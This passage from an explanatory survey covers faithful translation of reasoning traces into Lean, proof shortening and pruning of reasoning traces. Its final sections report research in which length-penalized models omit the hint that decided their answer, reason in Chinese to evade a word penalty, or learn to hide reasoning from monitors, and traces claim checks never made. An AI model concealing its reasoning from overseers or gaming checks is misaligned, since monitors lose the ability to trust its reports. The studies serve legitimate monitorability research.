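Some translation errors are trivial to a reader but not to a solver. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that if a translation uses the name "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, a solver treats them as unrelated. A translation may also drop the word "all" or add an unstated premise. The checklist in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes reversed implications, misplaced negations, wrong numbers and swapped roles (who did what to whom). Two experts who reviewed 100 machine-written Lean statements for *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) found cases where "if and only if" had become a one-way implication.

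Such errors add up over a trace. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports that, in a manual review, 90 of 108 translated steps (83.3%) from proofs about computer programs were correct. If errors were independent and equally common elsewhere, only about 16% of ten-step traces would have no mistranslated step.

Cornish and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistranslation. Error induction turns a valid step into a false formal statement, and silent correction turns an invalid step into a true one. Semantic drift covers any other change of meaning. Silent correction is the most harmful of the three for checking a trace, because it hides the mistakes the check is supposed to find.

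To measure it, they had a model make a small change to each of 12,784 valid steps to make it invalid. They gave the altered steps to eight translation systems and tried to prove the translations in Lean. A provable translation of an invalid step can't be faithful.

One original step starts from 3ˣ = 5 and derives 45, which the altered version changes to 51. A translator called Kimina treated x as a real number in the original but as a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premises became contradictory and the wrong value followed from them. Separately testing whether the premises are consistent would expose this fault.

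All four translators trained specifically for Lean silently corrected many steps. Goedel, the best of the four on valid steps, did this more often than the others on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the training causes these corrections because it rewards provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected steps much less often.

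If a solver accepts a step, that therefore shows only that one formula follows from others. The formulas may still misstate the trace, and the premises may be false. A rejection is also weak evidence that the step is wrong, because the step may have been mistranslated or a needed premise may be missing.

### Tax, medicine and civil procedure

Feng and colleagues tested their system on ProofWriter's logic puzzles and on questions about tax law and biomedical research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces and did the translating. When a trace failed, the model received the reasons and revised the trace.

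| | Tax law | Biomedicine | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all traces | 80.0% | 81.4% | 75.8% |
| Traces that passed | 15.2% | 25.3% | 45.2% |
| Right answers among those that passed | 87.0% | 84.3% | 94.1% |
| Traces that passed after revision | 25.2% | 33.4% | 60.1% |
| Right answers after revision, all traces | 81.4% | 82.0% | 74.1% |

Passing the check was a useful sign of a right answer on the puzzles but a weak one in the other two fields. Only about a sixth of the right tax answers had traces that passed. Revision made many more traces pass but had little effect on the answers, and slightly fewer puzzle answers were right than before. Models can evidently learn from the feedback to write traces that pass without learning to reason any better.

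Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, used a judge model instead of a solver. They tested five models on 175 university-level questions about US civil procedure. GPT-4o, the best of them, chose the right answer 73.7% of the time, but it did so with no errors in any premise only 44.5% of the time. The judge, also GPT-4o, found 84% to 91% of the faulty premises that people identified in a sample. It had more trouble telling whether a set of correct premises was complete, which is what a premise graph is supposed to show.

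One question concerns Marla, who is in Denver for a two-year course and may or may not stay afterwards. Under the rule supplied with the question, a person's domicile is where they live and intend to remain indefinitely. "Indefinitely" here means without a definite plan to leave, so her open-ended plans make Colorado her domicile. One trace contains the plausible but mistaken step that her intent is ambiguous. A solver would detect this mistake only if the translation had captured the legal meaning of "indefinitely".

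## Shorter formal proofs

With a sound checker, a program can do much more to shorten a formal proof than remove unused premises. It can replace a whole page with a different argument, run the checker, and restore the old version if the new one fails.

### Why AI provers write long proofs

People and models usually write Lean proofs as a series of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "go through every case". Lean runs the tactics to build a proof term, the full formal derivation. Lean's kernel checks only the proof term.

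Developers often train models to write such proofs by reinforcement learning, rewarding every proof that Lean accepts. A proof with fifty needless steps gets the same reward as a short one, so a model isn't penalized for adding tactics in case one of them helps. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) gives an extreme example from ByteDance's system, Seed-Prover. Its proof of the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the informal proof.

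*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) notes that more than a third of the proofs written by the first language-model prover for Lean, from 2021, were shorter than those in Mathlib.

The simplest tools for shortening proofs only delete steps. *AXLE* (2026) describes a tool that removes tactics that have no effect and intermediate claims that nothing refers to. The tool repeats this until nothing changes, since each deletion can make another possible, and undoes any round that causes an error. *NanoProof* (2026) reports that pruning redundant tactics simplified 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic in a typical training run. ImProver (2024) instead prompts GPT-4o to rewrite proofs. According to Gu and colleagues, it can shorten proofs written by people but does badly on the very long proofs produced by provers trained with reinforcement learning.

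### How ProofOptimizer learns to shorten

ProofOptimizer shortens Lean proofs using a linter and a language model with seven billion parameters. The linter first removes tactics that change nothing. The model then proposes shorter versions of the whole proof, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. Length is the number of words and symbols in the Lean code, excluding comments, so a long name counts the same as a short one.

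No large collection of proofs paired with shorter versions existed, so Gu and colleagues had the model create its own. They started from 145,000 machine-written proofs and used expert iteration, which repeats three steps:

1. The model writes four shorter versions of each proof.
2. Lean finds the shortest valid one. If it is at least 20% shorter than the original, the pair becomes training data.
3. The model trains on these pairs, and the next round starts from the shortened proofs.

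They also tried reinforcement learning, where the reward was the fraction by which a valid proof was shortened, or zero if the proof was invalid. They tested on proofs that another model, Goedel-Prover-V2, had written for 194 problems from miniF2F (mostly school competition problems) and 75 from PutnamBench (university competition problems). The table shows the average reduction per proof, not counting what the linter had already removed.

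| Model | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Before training to shorten | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

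Reinforcement learning made single attempts much better, but it also made them more alike. With 32 attempts instead of one, the model trained by expert iteration gained 18 points on PutnamBench, while the model that practised on the test proofs gained less than half a point. This loss of diversity matters because a checker can reject failed attempts, so a model that occasionally finds a very short proof can be more useful than one that reliably finds a fairly short one.

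Gu and colleagues therefore used the expert-iteration model for their main results. In each round, they sampled 64 versions of each proof, kept the shortest valid one, and started the next round from it. After six rounds, they ran two more with 1,024 samples per proof and made the sampling more random to get more varied proposals. The average miniF2F proof shrank from 334 tokens to 75, and the average PutnamBench proof from 1,468 to 811.

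### Two ways to average

The fall from 334 to 75 is a reduction of 78%, but Gu and colleagues report an average reduction of 87.9%. On PutnamBench the two figures are 45% and 57.2%. They differ because the lower figure is calculated from total lengths, which long proofs dominate, while the higher one is an average that gives every proof equal weight.

The average percentage reduction per proof was larger here than the percentage reduction in average length, because long proofs were harder to shorten. Some miniF2F proofs shrank to a single tactic, while most attempts to shorten a PutnamBench proof were invalid. For example, if one proof shrinks from 100 tokens to 5 and another from 900 to 450, the reductions are 95% and 50%, an average of 72.5%. But the average length falls from 500 to 227.5, a reduction of only 54.5%.

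Seed-Prover's four olympiad proofs were longer still. With up to 4,096 samples per round and about 3,000 hours of GPU time per problem, ProofOptimizer shortened three of them by 50% to 54%. The fourth, which had 4,357 lines, shrank by 44%, from 36,478 tokens to 20,506. Each olympiad proof contained 14 to 88 separate theorems, and the system shortened each theorem's proof separately without changing the theorem's statement. It therefore couldn't remove a theorem that another approach would make unnecessary.

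### Repairing failures, and training on the results

Repairing invalid attempts rarely produced a new shortest proof, though many might have needed only a small correction. Gu and colleagues gave them, with Lean's error messages, to Goedel-Prover-V2. On miniF2F it repaired 62% of them, but even after linting, only 4.8% of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best one already found. On PutnamBench it repaired 17%, and 1.8% of those were shorter than the previous best. Most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals. The repairing model had learned to write correct proofs but not short ones, and it tended to put back what the shortening model had removed.

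Making new attempts to shorten the proofs was a better use of computation than repair and linting, which brought the average miniF2F proof down to 132 tokens. Another 64 attempts from the same starting point brought it to 130, and 64 attempts from the best proof so far brought it to 125. Both sets of attempts used a smaller model that also writes much less per attempt.

Shortened proofs may also be better training data. Gu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on original proofs averaging 147 tokens and another on shortened proofs of the same theorems, averaging 85. The second copy scored about two percentage points higher on miniF2F, a result they call preliminary. The next section looks at whether shortening also helps with traces in ordinary language.

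### Shorter proofs are usually faster to check, but not always

After shortening, 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs ran at least 10% faster in Lean, and 22 ran at least 50% faster. Of the 194 miniF2F proofs, 114 ran at least 10% faster and 56 at least 50% faster. But the longest olympiad proof, which became 44% shorter, still took 392 seconds, down from 400.

Some shortened proofs ran far slower than the originals, because a single word in Lean can start a long calculation. One problem is to show that if two positive whole numbers m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, then m + n is at least 72. Both proofs assume the sum is less than 72, so m and n are each at most 71. The original goes through the 71 values of m, uses a fast arithmetic tactic to rule out 69 of them, and tries values of n only for the other two. The shortened proof leaves out the fast tactic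 and goes through all 5,041 pairs. It took 74.6 seconds, compared with 4.9 for the original.

A system can optimize directly for speed. Gu and colleagues repeated the procedure but kept the version with the fewest "heartbeats", Lean's count of the work it does. This eliminated the slow proofs on miniF2F and raised the number that ran at least 10% faster from 114 to 138, but the average proof was 96 tokens long instead of 75.

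### Short proofs that explain less

A shorter proof is quicker to read, but it may leave out the reasons. In another of Gu and colleagues' examples, each term of a sequence is 1 more than the term before, and the first 98 terms add up to 137. The goal is to show that the even-numbered terms, from the 2nd to the 98th, add up to 93.

The original Lean proof contains the argument a student might give. If the term before the first is u, then the nth term is u + n. The 98 terms add up to 98u + 4,851, which has to equal 137, so 49u = −2,357. The even-numbered terms add up to 49u + 2,450, which is 93. The shortened proof is twelve times slower and has two tactics, one that writes out all the sums and one that solves the resulting equations. A reader learns from it that the problem is routine for a computer, but not that every term can be written as u + n.

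Shortening can also make a proof's structure easier to see. One PutnamBench proof went from 320 tokens to 34, and the short version is clearly an induction with three starting cases and one general step, each finished by a single tactic. The long version uses the same induction, but several layers of restated goals obscure it. Readers can't tell from length alone whether shortening removed repetition, as it did here, or the idea of the proof, as in the previous example.

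### How lemmas shorten a proof

A lemma is a fact that, once proved, can be reused later in a proof. Suppose a robot can reach step 0 of a staircase and can get from any step x to step x + 1. The goal is to prove that it can reach step 1,024.

The direct proof uses the second premise 1,024 times. A shorter proof first uses that premise twice to show that the robot can get from any step x to x + 2. Using this lemma twice gives a second lemma, that the robot can get from x to x + 4, and so on. The tenth lemma is that the robot can get from any x to x + 1,024. Proving each of the ten lemmas uses the previous fact twice, and the proof then applies the last lemma once at step 0, for a total of 21 uses instead of 1,024. With twenty lemmas, proving that the robot can reach step 1,048,576 takes 41 uses.

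In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved the cut elimination theorem, which gives a procedure for turning any proof in a standard system of logic into one without lemmas. As Aryal explains, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov later showed that the proof without lemmas can be larger than any fixed tower of exponentials in the size of the original.

For a proof of size n, a tower with one exponential is 2ⁿ and a tower with two is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. If n is 3, towers with one, two and three exponentials are 8, 256 and 2²⁵⁶, which has 78 digits. The theorem means that for any fixed number of exponentials, some proofs grow by more than that tower when their lemmas are removed, although one exponential is enough for the staircase.

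George Boolos's *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984) gives an example that can be proved in a few pages using a handful of lemmas. Without lemmas, the proof would be too long to write down in the physical universe.

### When a lemma is worth stating

Aryal measured how close real proofs come to this. Some proofs in Mathlib contain hundreds of nested lemmas and would be 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times as long without them, but such proofs are rare. 74% of the intermediate claims inside Mathlib's proofs are used exactly once, so they organize the proof without making it shorter.

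If a claim's proof has p steps and the claim has u uses, stating it separately saves space when

(u − 1) × p > u + 1

The left side is the length of the extra copies that naming the claim avoids, and the right side is the length that naming it adds. For a claim with a ten-step proof and three uses, naming it saves 20 steps and adds 4. With one use it saves nothing, so naming the claim always makes the proof longer, though it may still help a reader.

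Aryal used this rule to compare Mathlib with 96 projects from the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the OpenAI proofs with at least ten steps, 40% were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib and 26% in two research projects written by people. A typical case is an equation stated as a separate claim, proved with one arithmetic tactic, and used once.

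The OpenAI proofs also lacked lemmas that would have shortened them. Aryal removed every intermediate claim, looked for parts that then occurred more than once, and calculated how much space naming the worthwhile ones would save. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73% of the available compression (measured on a logarithmic scale), and the OpenAI proofs achieved 31%. Part of this gap comes from tactics that insert long, repetitive derivations into the proof term, which no author can reorganize. Among proofs without such tactics, the figures were 86% and 55%.

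People also miss chances to shorten proofs. Mathlib's proof that the Cartan matrix of E₈ has determinant 1 has 561,653 steps, and naming the repeated parts would reduce it to 21,052.

This measure finds only exact repeats. It would miss the staircase lemmas, because each use starts from a different step. Mathematicians value general lemmas of this kind most, and nobody has yet measured them on this scale.

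Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written news item and so a weak source, summarizes a study comparing 192 main theorems from OpenAI with those of 51 human-led projects. For statements of similar length, the AI proofs were about twenty times longer. Both people and AI systems were less likely to build on a theorem if its proof spelled out in full what separate lemmas could have covered. Maintenance shortened the human proofs by only a few percent over several years, so it is unlikely to close the gap.

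### Finding useful lemmas in old proofs

A library's named theorems are a tiny part of what its proofs establish. Kaliszyk and Urban (2014), in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, recorded every step when the proof assistant HOL Light processed Flyspeck. The library then had 23,323 named theorems. Proving them took about 1.7 billion small inferences, each of which produced a statement that could serve as a lemma. Removing exact duplicates left 159 million statements.

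Kaliszyk and Urban give several reasons to think the named theorems aren't the best choice for a prover. People name theorems partly by tradition or taste. Some strong facts have no name, so their proofs recur throughout the library, while some named theorems are duplicates or weaker versions of others. When a selector ranks premises by their similarity to the goal, near-duplicates can also crowd out other facts the proof needs.

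Kaliszyk and Urban chose lemmas by criteria much like those of an earlier tool by Stephan Schulz, the creator of the prover E. The tool picks short statements with long proofs, since these save the most work. It measures a proof's length only back to the axioms or to lemmas it has already chosen. Once it picks a lemma, statements a few steps beyond it have short proofs and lose most of their value, so the next lemma comes from somewhere else. Kaliszyk and Urban also considered PageRank, and Lean Graph Search now uses a variant of it to find premises.

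Uninteresting inferences can swamp the rest, a problem similar to MaSh's polluted records. Putting a polynomial into standard form, for example, can take tens of thousands of them. Kaliszyk and Urban therefore also built a smaller graph, with about a million statements, based on calls to tactics instead of single inferences. They report that adding mined lemmas to the available facts, together with learned premise selection, made provers significantly better at proving new conjectures in Flyspeck.

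### The shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most dramatic shortening of a formal proof so far took five days. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

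According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, volunteers first tried deleting everything the final theorems don't refer to, but this would have cut the code by only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof. Most of the rest builds tools for that argument, including established mathematics that Lean's library lacked.

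On November 25 the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau, with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it proves the same five theorems, and six checkers accepted it. According to Jay, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server. The new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary machine that already has Mathlib.

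Searching for unused code reveals little about how short a proof could be. In this comparison, about 92% of the original code was in use, yet writing the proof differently made nearly all of it unnecessary. Deleting premises from the longer proof of g likewise reveals little about how short a proof of g could be.

Sernau and colleagues also posted a second edition for people to read, with a clearer structure and more explanation. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one.

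Neither edition settles whether people understand the proof. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, notes a similar concern that some readers felt OpenAI's proofs offered no insight, and looks for help in research on how programmers understand code. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann hypothesis proof in the style of classical number theory, with help from several AI models. The November 22 version, based on the original code, is 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright, although Lean had already accepted the whole proof.

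## Shortened traces as training data

Developers train models on shortened reasoning traces, as they do on shortened formal proofs. The main aim is to save computation, because a model that imitates shorter traces answers faster and at lower cost.

Much of a typical trace is rechecking. For *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the steps of 3,335 traces into those that advance the solution and those that review earlier work. The average trace had about 28 steps, about 17 of them reviews. The researchers describe two wasteful habits: checking every step, however trivial, and checking the same conclusion repeatedly.

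### Ways to choose what to cut

Pruning methods differ in what they remove and how they choose it:

- **By token.** TokenSkip, for example, estimates the importance of each token and drops the least important.
- **By step.** Yu and colleagues' necessity test replaces one step at a time and reruns the model.
- **By predictive loss.** If the text is about as easy for a model to predict without a step, the step goes.
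- **By position in a graph.** A model links each step to the earlier ones it relies on, and a program removes steps that little else depends on.

Developers can also get shorter traces without editing any. They can sample several answers to each problem and train on the shortest correct one, or reward brevity during reinforcement learning.

### Cutting reasoning and cutting checks

*Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Prune-on-Logic, which combines predictive loss with a graph of the steps in each trace. To build the graph, Gemini 2.5 Pro splits the trace into steps and connecting phrases ("Now I need to check..."), then links the steps. A step is a candidate for removal if it has exactly one link in and one link out.

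The system scores each candidate step by comparing the perplexity of that stretch of the trace with and without the step. Perplexity is exp(−average ln p), where p is the probability a model gives each token. If removing the step lowers the typical probability from ½ to ¼, the perplexity rises from 2 to 4 and the step scores 2. The system removes the lowest-scoring steps first.

The researchers cut reasoning steps, verification steps or both, and trained two small models on the shortened traces. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets. The ranges cover three amounts of partial cutting.

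| Steps cut from the training traces | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 57.0% |
| Some, of either kind | 47.2–52.0% | 53.7–57.4% |
| Some reasoning steps | 53.6–54.4% | 55.6–59.0% |
| Some verification steps | 53.6–57.1% | 57.3–59.0% |
| All, of both kinds | 10.4% | 18.1% |
| All reasoning steps | 38.1% | 41.5% |
| All verification steps | 62.9% | 63.0% |

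Both models were most accurate when trained on traces with every verification step removed, but their answers became only 6% and 10% shorter. When only some of these steps were removed, the Llama model did slightly worse than when trained on full traces. The best results did not depend on the perplexity score, since removing every verification step requires no ranking. When the score was used to choose which steps to cut, accuracy ranged from 10.5 points below that of full traces to 2 points above.

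Some of the gain may be luck. About half of it comes from AMC23, a set of competition problems on which Llama's score rose from 65% to 80%. All the AMC23 scores are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 problems, so Llama solved only six more.

Another result looks like a technical fault. When the researchers cut only the connecting phrases within the checks, average accuracy fell to 31.8% for Llama and 30.4% for Qwen. Llama then solved 2.5% of the AMC23 problems but 28.3% of those from AIME, a harder competition. A model that could no longer reason would probably not do better on the harder problems, so the drop in accuracy may come from the format of its answers or the way they were scored.

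### Whether a pruned trace still leads to the answer

Yuan and colleagues prune only review steps. They remove a review if fewer than two later steps depend on it, directly or indirectly, or if it lies in the last tenth of the graph's depth. This shortened the average trace from 6,468 tokens to 4,439.

To test whether pruning had removed essential reasoning, they gave 1,000 traces to a seven-billion-parameter model and had it answer each question eight times. They measured consistency by squaring each distinct answer's share of the eight responses and adding the squares, so it is 100% if all eight agree.

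| Trace supplied | Right answers | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.95% | 99.60% |
| Pruned | 93.70% | 90.69% |
| Simply cut to the same length | 73.60% | 69.10% |

Pruning hurt accuracy far less than truncation did. But truncation is a weak baseline if it removes the end of a trace, where the answer usually is. Deleting the same number of steps at random would have been a fairer comparison. Pruning raised the error rate from 1.05% with full traces to 6.30%, so some of the reviews it removed evidently helped the model.

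This experiment shows how well a model can use a trace it is given, not what it learns from training on such traces. Separately, the researchers trained the same model and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%, and its answers shrank from 8,134 tokens to 4,660. However, the model was trained in three stages, in which it first imitated pruned traces, then learned to prefer less redundant answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning with a length penalty. The comparison of stages doesn't include a model trained on the unpruned traces, so how much pruning contributed is unknown.

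### Counting faulty and redundant steps

A trace with fewer tokens doesn't necessarily have fewer steps. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) give two solutions to 147 + 264 + 189 + 200, one with 13 terse steps and 242 tokens and the other with 6 fuller steps and 348 tokens. When they sampled many correct solutions to each training problem, the solution with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps for only 34% of the problems.

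ChainPrune looks for traces that are short in both respects. It samples 16 attempts at a problem and merges steps that have nearly the same meaning, so it can join the beginning of one attempt to the end of another. It then trains the model to prefer a short correct path over one that is much longer, or one that is longer and wrong.

Three judge models labelled the steps of MATH-500 answers generated before and after this training. An "invalid reflection" is a check or correction that achieves nothing.

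| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 92.4% | 93.0% | +0.6 points |
| Average steps per answer | 146 | 72 | −51% |
| Faulty steps | 102 | 43 | −58% |
| Invalid reflections | 124 | 47 | −62% |
| Redundant steps | 132 | 45 | −66% |

Pan and colleagues don't give the total number of steps for the last three rows. Since the answers had half as many steps after training, most of the reduction would have occurred even if the average step had been no better. Relative to the number of steps, faulty steps fell by about 15%, invalid reflections by 23% and redundant steps by 31%. These figures are rough because the average number of steps treats each paragraph as a step, while GPT-4o divided the answers differently for the judges.

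The researchers also tried training on the shortest correct attempt, which lowered accuracy on MATH-500 to 90.4%. This loss came mostly from the training objective, not from choosing by length, because accuracy was 92.8% when they repeated the test with ChainPrune's objective, which also directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Merging attempts shortened answers by about another 9% and added 0.2 points on MATH-500 and 2.5 points on AIME.

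### What justifies a cut

After ProofOptimizer shortens a proof, Lean checks the entire new proof. None of these three pruning methods has an equivalent test. Prune-on-Logic relies on how predictable the text is, but a model can often predict a line that doesn't follow from what remains. Yuan and colleagues rely on a model-generated graph. ChainPrune relies on similarity of meaning and on whether merging makes the model less certain of the text. People usually accept a shortened trace because it still ends in the right answer.

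The right answer can survive when its justification doesn't. Suppose a model has to solve √(x + 6) = x:

1. Squaring both sides gives x + 6 = x².
2. So x² − x − 6 = 0, which means (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0.
3. So x is 3 or −2.
4. Check: √(3 + 6) = 3, which works, but √(−2 + 6) = 2, not −2.
5. The answer is 3.

Line 4 is part of the argument because squaring can introduce false solutions. But it looks like a routine check, and only line 5 depends on it. If the model that builds the graph labels line 4 a review, Yuan and colleagues' rule will remove it. The shortened trace still ends in 3, but nothing in it rules out −2, and a sound checker would reject a proof with that gap.

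Losing the checks matters for training. The equation √(x + 6) = −x leads to the same three lines, with the same two candidates, but its answer is −2. Without the checks, the two traces would differ only in their first equation and their answer, with nothing to explain why the answers differ. A model trained on such examples might learn to guess, perhaps by always picking the positive number.

### Whether failed attempts and rechecks are waste

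A finished proof can leave out failed attempts and rechecks because a program will catch any mistake, but a model answering a new question usually has to catch its own mistakes.

Looking only at successful traces makes rechecks seem less useful than they are. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems at the first attempt, rechecks all 100 answers, and repairs five of its ten mistakes. Of the 95 traces that end in a right answer, 90 contain a recheck that changed nothing, so about 95% of the rechecks in those traces seem unnecessary. But without rechecking, the model would have solved 90 problems instead of 95.

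Zhao and colleagues got a five- or six-point gain by removing all rechecks, which is the best evidence that models can do without them. They suggest that small models lack the capacity to learn from long, self-critical traces. They didn't test larger models, which may be different.

By contrast, Yuan and colleagues found that pruned traces led to six times as many errors as full ones. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences expressing doubt have a large influence, which also suggests that shortening traces can do harm.

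None of the three pruning studies tests removing only the abandoned attempts. The closest evidence comes from Opedal, Re and colleagues, who used logic puzzles to teach models to search. On the puzzles with the largest search spaces, models trained to imitate Dijkstra's algorithm did better than models trained to imitate the most efficient searches. The algorithm takes steps that the final proof doesn't use, and these may have shown the models how to search when they don't know the way to the goal.

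Whether a step is unnecessary may also depend on how hard the problem is for the model. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) argues that a uniform length penalty may punish long reasoning that a problem needs. Its method penalizes length only on problems the model has already mastered.

A pruning rule could also treat checks differently depending on what they found. Yuan and colleagues' rule does this to some extent, because a check that uncovers a mistake usually has later steps that depend on it. But the rule removes every review in the last tenth of the graph, so if a model corrects itself there, the rule could delete "no, that's wrong" and leave a wrong result followed by a right one.

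### Whether rewarding brevity makes traces harder to follow

A length reward encourages a model to write less but doesn't specify what to leave out. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* that researchers judge compression almost entirely by accuracy and tokens saved. They found that compression often makes models less safe, more prone to invent facts, or less reliable across languages.

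In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers, and measured the effect on the traces themselves. A judge model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility (whether a person could understand it unaided). The score is the geometric mean of the two, so a trace with coverage 1 and legibility 4 scores 2.

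| Questions | Before | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The losses are small but consistent. Anwar and colleagues partly reversed them with further training that rewarded a trace if it made the model's own output more predictable than other traces for the same question did. On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

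Whether a monitor can still use a shortened trace depends on what it is looking for. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models with between four and eight billion parameters, using three kinds of length reward:

- ThinkPrune cuts every attempt off at a fixed length before scoring it, so attempts that are already short face no further pressure.
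- L1 puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 512 tokens", and penalizes answers that are longer or shorter.
- A group penalty compares attempts at the same problem. It rewards correct answers for being shorter than the others, but never rewards a wrong answer for being short.

The researchers then added cues that might sway the models, and had another model, the monitor, judge from the trace alone whether a cue had influenced the answer. When the cue was information about the user's opinions, the monitor did almost as well as before, even with traces up to 70% shorter. On medical questions with a misleading hint, scores fell only slightly for most models, but L1 with a 512-token target did much worse. On a scale that combines detections and false alarms, the score for one Qwen model fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

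One question describes a 15-year-old with muscle rigidity and a fever after surgery. The right drug is dantrolene, but the prompt adds that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model chose cyproheptadine before and after training with a 512-token target. In its original trace, the model gave the hint as its reason. In the shortened trace, it argued for the drug on clinical grounds and didn't mention the hint. Among all answers that followed a hint, the monitor classified 6% as ignoring the hint before training and 40% after.

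Trace length poorly predicted how much a trace concealed. An Olmo model with a 512-token target wrote longer traces than a Qwen model trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 to the Qwen model's 0.83. The more training had shortened a model's traces, the more its score fell. Long traces can also be uninformative. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), the models with the longest traces were those that had learned to hide their reasoning from a monitor.

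Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested how much a model's trace helps other models predict its answers to similar questions. In 11 of 15 settings, traces helped less after training, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. Before training, for example, the Olmo model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and almost nobody else. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes for 91% of those patients and about a quarter of patients with normal levels. Its traces still presented glucose as the main factor, but this was now less useful for predicting its answers. In the other four settings, traces helped at least as much as before, including one in which they had become 65% shorter.

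These studies used models as judges and monitors, so they don't show how well people can follow the shortened traces. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitoring. Some of the models got around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese is written without spaces between words. Many people couldn't read those traces, though a model easily could. *ORION* (2025) introduces a compressed symbolic language for reasoning, with example traces for 40,000 mathematics problems, and people would have to learn the notation before they could check the reasoning.

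## Whether a trace records what produced the answer

Training that rewards brevity can lead a model to leave out what decided its answer, as happened with the hint about cyproheptadine. Unshortened traces can have the same omission. Checking the argument in a trace won't reveal the omission, because an argument can be correct without being the reason for the answer.

### Search, log and proof

Theorem proving separates three things that a reasoning trace mixes. The search is everything a prover does while it looks for a proof. The log lists the statements the prover derived and what it derived each one from. The proof is the part of the log that the goal depends on.

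Suppose a prover receives the six premises from the first section, numbered 1 to 6 in their listed order, and adds two lines to its log:

- 7. b (from 1 and 2)
- 8. g (from 4 and 5)

To extract the proof, a program starts at line 8 and follows the references back to c and "c implies g". This leaves out line 7. The log itself omits much of the search, including that the prover tried to combine d with the other premises and derived nothing, and why it started on c before it had finished with b.

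A checker confirms that each line of the proof is a premise or follows from earlier lines, so if the premises are true, the goal is true too. It doesn't examine the search that produced those lines, and the proof would be just as valid if the prover had picked c at random. The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude had found it.

A prover's log is also reliable, because the program writes each line as part of the step it records. A reasoning trace has no such guarantee. Each new token can depend on everything the model has written so far, so the trace helps produce the answer. But a model can write "I checked the multiplication again" without having checked anything, and the trace doesn't record the computation that selects each token.

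### Why a valid argument doesn't settle the matter

Someone might ask a model whether g follows from the six premises and add, "I'm fairly sure it does." Suppose the model agrees because of that remark, then writes that c and "c implies g" give g. The argument is valid, so it is enough for anyone who only wants to know whether g follows. But someone deciding whether to rely on the model learns little from it, because the model might agree just as readily about a statement that doesn't follow.

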